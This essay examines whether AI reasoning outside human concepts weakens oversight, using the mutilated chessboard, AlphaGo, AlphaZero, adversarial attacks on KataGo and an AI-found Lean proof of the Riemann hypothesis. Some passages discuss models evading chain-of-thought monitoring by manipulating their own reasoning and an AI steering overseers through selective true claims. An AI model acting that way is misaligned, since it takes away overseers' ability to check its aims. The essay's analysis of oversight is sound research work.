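# Whether AI reasoning outside human concepts is harder to oversee

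## What does it mean for an AI to reason outside human concepts, and what must an overseer check?

Oversight of an AI system means deciding whether to accept its outputs and actions. The *overseer*, who makes that decision, is a person or a weaker AI that people trust. Oversight is fairly simple when the overseer has more knowledge of the subject than the system, but increasingly the system has more. AI systems beat the best human players at board games, design proteins that work in the laboratory, and answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. People often cannot explain how such systems reach their answers.

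Researchers have proposed overseeing systems like these by reading the *chain of thought* (the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts), by having two AIs debate in front of a judge, or by having a computer check every step of a proof. How well any of these methods could work depends on what "outside human concepts" means, and the phrase covers several different situations. An old domino puzzle illustrates the mildest one.

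### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, so the dominoes have exactly the same total area as the 62 remaining squares.

Someone who tries to cover the board with dominoes will keep failing, but repeated failures don't prove that the task is impossible, since the next arrangement might work. The proof comes from the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists.

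The colours play no part in the rules for placing dominoes, so the puzzle would be the same on a plain grid. A *framing* is the set of concepts and the representation that someone uses to pose a problem and work on it. A *reformulation* restates the problem in a different framing that makes it easier to solve. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used this example to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge around it. McCarthy also noticed that the idea takes little explaining. The sentence "A domino covers two squares of opposite color" is enough for some people, while others need to be told that the two missing squares are the same colour.

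The puzzle was hard for computers for a long time. *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* (McCarthy, 1964) predicted that it would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs, because the counting argument does not translate readily into the logical language those programs used. Raw search eventually solved the puzzle on the 8×8 board. A program by Mark Stickel took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s desktop machine to show that a formula in 256 variables, which describes the possible domino positions, has no solution.

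The difficulty returns with larger boards. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that a modern solver produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses (short either-or statements) for a 20×20 board. Faster hardware doesn't solve the problem, because any proof of the standard encoding that uses only resolution, the basic rule for combining two clauses into a third, must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

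Bryant and colleagues solve this by adding variables that carry a running total from each column to the next. A horizontal domino adds 1 if its left half lies on one colour and 2 if it lies on the other, and the total keeps only the remainder after division by 3. The total starts at 2, stays at 2 across the board, and then contradicts what the last column requires. This expresses the colouring argument in a solver's proof language. These proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to about 140×140, or up to about 380×380 if they can also reuse lemmas. Beyond that size, the proof has fewer clauses than the problem statement.

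So a framing can be hard to find and easy to check. How hard it is to find depends partly on who is looking. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that chess players solved the puzzle faster than other people, with less surprise and more certainty. The two groups did equally well on a coin puzzle where knowing chess is no help.

### Three kinds of distance from human thought

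The colouring is a new idea that people can learn. A much bigger example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed an upper limit in 1946, and experts believed it for eighty years. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that the model built arrangements of points that exceed this limit, using machinery from algebraic number theory developed for entirely different purposes. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language, which they could do only after discussing, simplifying and improving it.

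Teaching helps with this kind of distance, but it is slower than it sounds because somebody has to be capable of learning the idea. A community that already knew the number theory could absorb the Erdős result quickly. Park's larger complaint is that American budget cuts are shrinking such communities just as machines produce more for them to learn.

The 65-million-clause chessboard proof is remote for another reason: its steps are familiar, but there are too many for anyone to read. Each step is as simple as concluding "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". Reading one clause a second, without sleep, would take about two years, and the reader would probably still not understand why the dominoes can't cover the board. An argument can also be too broad to follow. If a conclusion rests on small pieces of several thousand papers, specialists may find no single step to dispute and still be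 unable to take in the whole argument.

Mechanical checking and compression help here, but teaching does not help much because the proof contains no hidden insight to teach. Bryant and colleagues observe that solver proofs are completely flat and repeat one pattern over and over, whereas mathematicians prove a lemma once and then apply it wherever they need it. Adding lemmas made their proof for a 1000×1000 board more than nine times smaller, though still hard to read.

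In the most extreme case, a language model might internally represent a distinction that affects its behaviour but for which people have no adequate concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates this possibility from milder cases, in which people were unlikely to reach an idea themselves but can state and test it once they are shown it. Researchers might know where in the network the distinction sits, measure when it is active, change it and record what happens, and still be unable to say what the model is distinguishing.

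Pierucci and colleagues argue that most properties of an idealised space of internal states have no description, because there are uncountably many such properties but only countably many finite descriptions (someone could in principle put the descriptions in a numbered list). The mathematics is correct, but it is little evidence about real models. The same count applies to ways of dividing up the points on a tabletop, and that doesn't show that tables contain inexpressible meanings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any such distinctions is an empirical question.

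An AI's concepts seem more likely to diverge from human ones in some areas than in others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an AI will probably keep everyday categories such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Divergence seems more likely in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts, and in specialised tasks, where a system may invent concepts to suit the job, as the inventors of chess had to invent the pawn. This argument doesn't rest on empirical evidence, but if it is right, it would be fairly good news for overseers, since most of the harms they want to prevent involve people and things that everyday concepts describe well.

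*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises a more difficult possibility: AI systems might develop mathematics that they can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. People might then struggle to recognise that a discovery had been made, and more teaching or reading would not solve this. If there is a remedy, it is experiment. An overseer can find the AI's representation, interfere with it and see what changes, much as a pharmacologist can learn what a drug does before anyone knows how it works.

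Real cases will mix these kinds. The Erdős disproof applied existing tools in a new area, so it was partly a new idea and partly a product of broad knowledge.

### Result, argument and aim

An overseer may want to check the *result* (whether the output is right), the *argument* (whether the reasons for it hold) or the *aim* (what the system was trying to achieve). People treat these as one thing in daily life because they usually go together.

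A result can be right even when the argument for it is wrong and whoever gives it has a hidden motive. Suppose a driver brings in a car with a rattle, and the mechanic says that the timing belt is worn, is causing the rattle, and needs replacing. The belt is worn, so the result is right, and a second garage could confirm it. But the rattle comes from a loose heat shield, so the argument is wrong. The mechanic also recommended the work because the garage pays a bonus on belts. Inspecting the car won't reveal that motive, though the driver might learn of it from the experience of many other customers or from the garage's pay scheme. The motive matters a good deal for the next visit, when the mechanic recommends something that no second garage can easily check.

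Even in the chessboard example, the result is separate from the argument, because several arguments show that dominoes can't cover the mutilated board. Shmuel Winograd of IBM found one that doesn't use colour. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes stick down into the third, and so on. These seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning applied to columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board would take 31 dominoes. If Winograd's proof had a mistake, an overseer could find it and still have no reason to doubt the result.

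An AI's aim hardly matters in a domino puzzle, but it matters in almost everything an AI agent does in the world. A sound argument does not guarantee a good aim. Park points out that a valid proof can optimise the wrong objective or faithfully answer a badly specified question. Whether the aim is good also depends little on how strange the system's concepts are, since a system could pursue a bad aim in plain English or a good one by means that nobody can follow.

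An AI's aim is hard to check because it concerns cases the overseer has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that future AIs need to keep to human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them. Observing good behaviour under supervision cannot establish that an AI would do this, however many correct results it produces.

### Discovering a claim and justifying it

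Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrived at a claim from what justifies it. Hans Reichenbach drew this distinction in 1938, and the two are called the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, the dream isn't evidence for or against the idea.

Until recently, whoever made a discovery generally understood it too. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers could therefore treat discovery and understanding as a single human practice. If machines make discoveries, explaining what a result means and why it matters becomes a separate job that remains with people.

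Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that this separation is often harmless. Many philosophers had concluded that scientists could not responsibly build knowledge on a trained neural network, because nobody can read off what rules it follows. Duede argues that this opacity does not matter if the network only suggests where to look and something else justifies what people find there.

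Duede's best example concerns knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of a knot and its algebraic ones, but had no clear notion of what the connection was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a list of geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%, so some connection probably existed. By checking which inputs mattered most to the predictions, the mathematicians cut the list to three numbers. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, guessed a formula, found knots that broke it, and repaired it. The theorem they ended with holds for every hyperbolic knot *K* and some fixed constant *c*:

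|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two more geometric measurements. The theorem means that twice the signature is never too far from the slope. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem does not depend on it.

A second example, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. The best existing theory of where aftershocks strike scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a neural network scored 0.85. Scientists then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that account for nearly all the variation in those forecasts. But a match with the network's forecasts is not in itself evidence of how rock behaves. Duede argues that the revised theory must be justified in the usual way, by fitting first principles and predicting aftershocks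 better than the old theory did. That seems right, so the strength of the case depends on those later tests.

Duede concedes that opacity is a real problem when people treat a network's output as the finding itself, or act on it directly, as with a medical diagnosis, because the reasons that would justify the output lie inside the network. A good track record gives the output some support, but Duede thinks it typically falls short of what most scientific disciplines require.

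Oversight raises two difficulties that the knot example does not. First, an AI agent that moves money or changes software may finish before anyone checks its justification. Second, a network that predicts knot signatures has no aims that an overseer needs to check, but a more capable system might steer people by choosing which true, well-supported claims to show them. Checking each claim on its merits would not detect this steering.

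### The worry as an argument

The worry about AI reasoning that people cannot follow can now take the form of two premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems increasingly succeed through framings that people lack.
2. Overseers can judge an AI system's work only by following its reasoning.
3. So oversight weakens as AI systems improve.

Some AI developers believe something close to the conclusion. Pachocki reports that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as models grow more capable, and that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought. The reasons given for relying less on monitoring are that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. These changes could weaken oversight even if models reasoned entirely in human concepts, so evidence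 that oversight is getting harder is not automatically evidence for premise 1.

The chessboard example shows that premise 2 is false as stated. If an AI had found the colouring after trying a million concepts that no person would recognise, an overseer could still check the one-line proof without knowing anything about the search. An overseer can even accept the result without following any argument, by having a program check the solver's 65 million clauses. The overseer then has to be satisfied only that the formula describes the board correctly and that the checker works.

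The puzzle also counts against the assumption that an unfamiliar framing makes checking harder. The unfamiliar framing, which used colours, made checking far easier, while the ordinary one, which used only domino positions, led to the unreadable proof. People can also learn a framing they lack, and most understand the colours within a minute of hearing about them.

Still, the chessboard is a kind example. It has an exact statement and a yes-or-no answer, and nobody has to wonder about the motives of the solver. Much of what people will want from AI systems is not like that, and for those cases a weaker version of premise 2 survives: *for some of what they have to check, overseers have no good test except following the reasoning.*

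The conclusion is therefore narrower. Oversight weakens in those places if AI systems come to depend on framings that people lack and cannot learn fast enough. Of the three things to check, the AI's aim seems the most vulnerable, because a correct answer is compatible with almost any motive. Results that nobody can test in time come next, such as advice on a policy whose effects will take twenty years to appear. Only evidence from actual systems can settle how much of an overseer's work falls into this class and whether the class grows as AI improves.

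## What have game-playing systems shown about moves people could not explain?

Board games gave people their first long experience of strong machine play they could not explain. Such play is also easiest to study in board games, because the rules are exact and every game ends with a clear result.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo picked its moves using neural networks and a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game.

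On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals considered shoulder hits on that line bad play, as *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) notes, because they let the opponent secure a lot of territory along the edge. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Some players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put this one in the wrong spot, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Lee thought for more than 12 minutes, lost the game, and later lost the match 4–1. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes Lee as saying of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

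DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That number measures only how unusual the move was. Google gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which won him that game.

Within months, professionals were trying early fifth-line plays themselves. This is better evidence that move 37 was good than AlphaGo's win, since AlphaGo might have won without it. The move gives up territory at the edge in exchange for influence over the centre. Go players had always made trades of that kind, but they had misjudged this one. So move 37 was a new idea that people could learn, like the colouring of the chessboard, though it took them months instead of a minute.

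### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so its concepts could have turned out very different from ours. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for human concepts.

McGrath and colleagues used a method called linear probing. They started with a concept that ordinary code can compute, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. They ran up to 100,000 positions through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at one layer. Then they looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that predicted the concept. If the sum also worked on new positions, that layer held the information in a simple form. They repeated this for over a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many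 stages of training.

Many human concepts turned up in AlphaZero, often at around 32,000 of its million training steps. The values it implicitly gave the pieces settled close to those beginners learn. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training and saw a similar progression. The earliest version misjudged the value of pieces, and later ones differed mainly in how well they handled king safety.

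A network doesn't necessarily use every concept that researchers can read from it. They could read one standard measure, called imbalance, from AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no influence on how AlphaZero evaluated positions. Probes also find only what people already know to look for. McGrath and colleagues used a method without human labels to break the later layers' activity into recurring patterns, and most of those patterns remain unexplained.

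Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have had no deep reason behind them. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, grandmasters consider two of Black's replies about equally good. In two of four training runs, the network ended up with roughly 90% of its preference on one reply, and in the other two it had nearly as much on the other. Someone who studied only one run could have spent a long time looking for an insight behind its choice.

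### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction (a vector) in the network's internal space that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another.

When AlphaZero searches, it produces a line of play that it favours and others that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations *t* moves into the favoured line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations at the same depth in a rejected one. The method solves this problem:

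minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present, so the constraints require more of the concept in the favoured line than in the rejected one at every step. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small forces most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, which means that any solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version has to rule that out.

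Schut and colleagues applied this to positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured concepts AlphaZero had learned late. They then filtered the results.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained this earlier version on examples of the concept and checked whether it improved more on new examples than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of the rest,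 leaving about 17 in every 1,000 candidates.

The remaining concepts were tested with four grandmasters, whom the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

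| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour appears to waste a move, but it matters in one continuation where White later gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn were not there. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it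 worked. The grandmaster's score on new puzzles for this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved putting space and active pieces ahead of material and king safety. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one. The preprint suggests that human players weigh these priorities differently by habit, and that teaching this concept may take more examples.

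Schut and colleagues call their study of four people a proof of concept, which seems right for such a small sample. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error calculated from their published counts is at least about 0.3, so the result is less certain than it looks, though still unlikely to be pure luck.

The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, or studied solutions to unrelated positions instead. The players may simply have learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas.

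The filters also limit what can be concluded about oversight from the study. It shows that the best players in the world can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas, but researchers had first selected ideas that a neural network could learn quickly. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The discarded vectors may have been old ideas, quirks of a single position, or ideas that are hard to teach.

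### How human Go changed

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, simulating 10,000 game patterns per move. A human move received a higher quality score the closer its expected win rate was to that of KataGo's move.

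The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scored 50.

The quality of players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before those programs, novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality scale. Afterwards, they scored about 0.09 points lower.

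Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. They found that move quality also rose among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's choice. It rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Memory alone can't easily explain all these improvements, so professionals seem to have absorbed something more general.

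The size of the change is less clear. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) compares the change with four centuries of games and finds that the programs disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the more AI feedback players had received, the less varied their openings were. A burst of novelty may simply reflect professionals moving from one set of standard openings to another. The main result also involves some circularity, because KataGo, the program used as the judge, belongs to the same family of programs that the players were learning from.

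AI's moves can still surprise Go players who have learned from it. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI. In July 2026 he played KataGo with a two-stone head start and lost the first game. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Shin saying that KataGo's third move was completely unexpected and made all the preparation useless.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

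By 2022 KataGo had an excellent record, and many professionals used it to check their own play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat it. This program could feed positions to KataGo's network and get the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, using at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

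The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a superhuman setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network misjudged how safe such rings were. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. One member of the team, a strong player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. This player even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an enormous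 advantage.

This gap was the reverse of the one in move 37, because the program lacked a concept that amateurs pick up easily. Its strength elsewhere had hidden the danger.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program, still using rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of that repair and two other defences by training new attackers against each. One of the other defences was nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

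| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Same version | Variant of the ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on more such positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another ring | 81% | 512 |
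| Vision transformer | Another ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped. The attack that won 81% of the time against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But the final attacker from those nine rounds still won 42% of its games against a defender that examined 65,536. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning a defence that works against rings in general.

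A program's record of success mainly shows an overseer how it performs under conditions like those tested. If a program wins 1,000 test games in a row, standard statistics suggest that it would lose fewer than about 3 in 1,000 further games of the same kind. The test provides almost no evidence about games that an opponent has steered into unusual positions. KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would do against ordinary opponents, but terrible evidence of how it would do against the one that steered games into such positions.

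A change in conditions can weaken a system's play even when no attacker causes it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network rated 2750, elite grandmaster strength, that drops towards amateur level in Chess960. This variant keeps the rules of chess almost unchanged but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness in KataGo by using a much weaker player, even though they could not explain most of KataGo's moves. An overseer who cannot follow a system's reasoning may therefore still be able to train another system to find its failures, although fixing those failures has proved much harder than finding them.

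### What games leave untested

That kind of search depends on harmless failures and a clear score, which games provide and much other work does not. Researchers could let KataGo lose thousands of games of Go and count the results. They can't let a power grid fail thousands of times, and there may be no agreed way to score advice about a twenty-year policy.

Even in Go, who wins can depend on the scoring rules. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues built beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass and end the game early. The attacker won under the computer scoring rules KataGo was trained to use, which gave KataGo no credit for areas where the attacker had left a few stray stones. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead and remove them before counting.

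Games also provide very little evidence about whether people can infer a system's aim from its moves, because engineers choose the aim and everyone knows it. 羊城晚报 explains that AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it played safe once it was ahead. Spectators who knew this could make sense of cautious moves that gave up points. If they had needed to infer the aim from the moves, they might have concluded that AlphaGo was playing badly or aiming for a close game. Similarly, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's strange bishop move could assume it was an attempt to win, and only had to work out how.

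## What happens when an AI proves a theorem that nobody can read?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of computer code. The result is right, but in the days after the release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. By contrast, a grandmaster who had missed AlphaZero's strange bishop move could explain it after studying the analysis.

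### The hypothesis and the new idea

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When *s* is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime number. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the function's properties therefore give information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many less predictable points. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the less predictable zeros lie on the line where the real part of *s* is ½.

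The positions of these zeros limit how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes below any number *x* above 2,657 is less than √*x* · ln(*x*) / (8π), which is about 1.1 million for a trillion. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

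Alpöge's proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system by building an extra polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even counting repeats. So if the extra polynomial is zero *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then *N* · *m* ≤ *d*, and there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions. For a given *d*, a larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

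This is hard to apply to the primes because repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. People detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Maier recounts that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum that runs to a million needs roughly a thousand lifts.

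An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three stages. The first uses the theta lifts and much other number theory to bound the difference between certain weighted sums over primes and their expected values. The difference stays below *x* to the power ½ + 9ε, for any small ε, on stretches of the number line that run from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) and occur arbitrarily far out. In the second stage, a zero to the right of Riemann's line would affect the sums there in a way the limit rules out, so no such zero exists. The third stage uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

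The second and third stages are well-understood mathematics. Almost all the difficulty, and almost all the length, lies in the first.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Maier reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the archive probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

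Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it was over 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the length surprised him more than the claim did.

Volunteers checked the code with several independent programs, and a day after the release the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true well before they understood why.

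### Attempts to shrink and explain the proof

The first volunteers tried to shorten the archive. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes rh-trim, a project that found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, many of them mature theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Little of the archive could be discarded, because deleting the code that the final theorems never use removed only about 8%, and even then the trimmed version would not compile.

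Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a new version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, with documentation and a navigation guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer can compile the compact edition in one or two hours. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the new version proves the same five theorems and has passed the same kinds of checks.

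Using the original's ratio of lines to pages, Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That is probably too low, since each line of compact code contains more reasoning. Even so, most of the original's length came from how Claude wrote the proof, not from what the theorem requires. The proof shrank from 17 million lines by a factor of about 200 within a week, so its original length was a poor measure of how far the argument lay from human thought.

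Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has tried to explain the proof in words. He posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, both written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language and works through the simplest case in full, but it doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright.

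That is real progress, because thirteen statements that a specialist can read are much easier to think about than 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and different people can work on different ones. But a reader of the guide still has to take the hardest part from the Lean code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' version of move 37, though Go players had only a single move to study.

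### Did the proof leave human concepts behind?

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, predicted in March 2026 that solving such a problem would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October he said on a podcast that it needed something beyond current AI. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls both remarks and concludes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

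Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, made a map to compare this proof with others. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics. He then sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into those fields with Claude's help, using the names of the files and of the results in them. AI had found two of the proofs (of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about fluid flow), and people had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

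Zador measured breadth in two ways. The first is an effective number of fields, which equals 1 if every step lies in one field and *N* if the steps are spread evenly over *N* fields. The second is the share of links between steps that join two different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with an effective number of 12 and a share of 29%.

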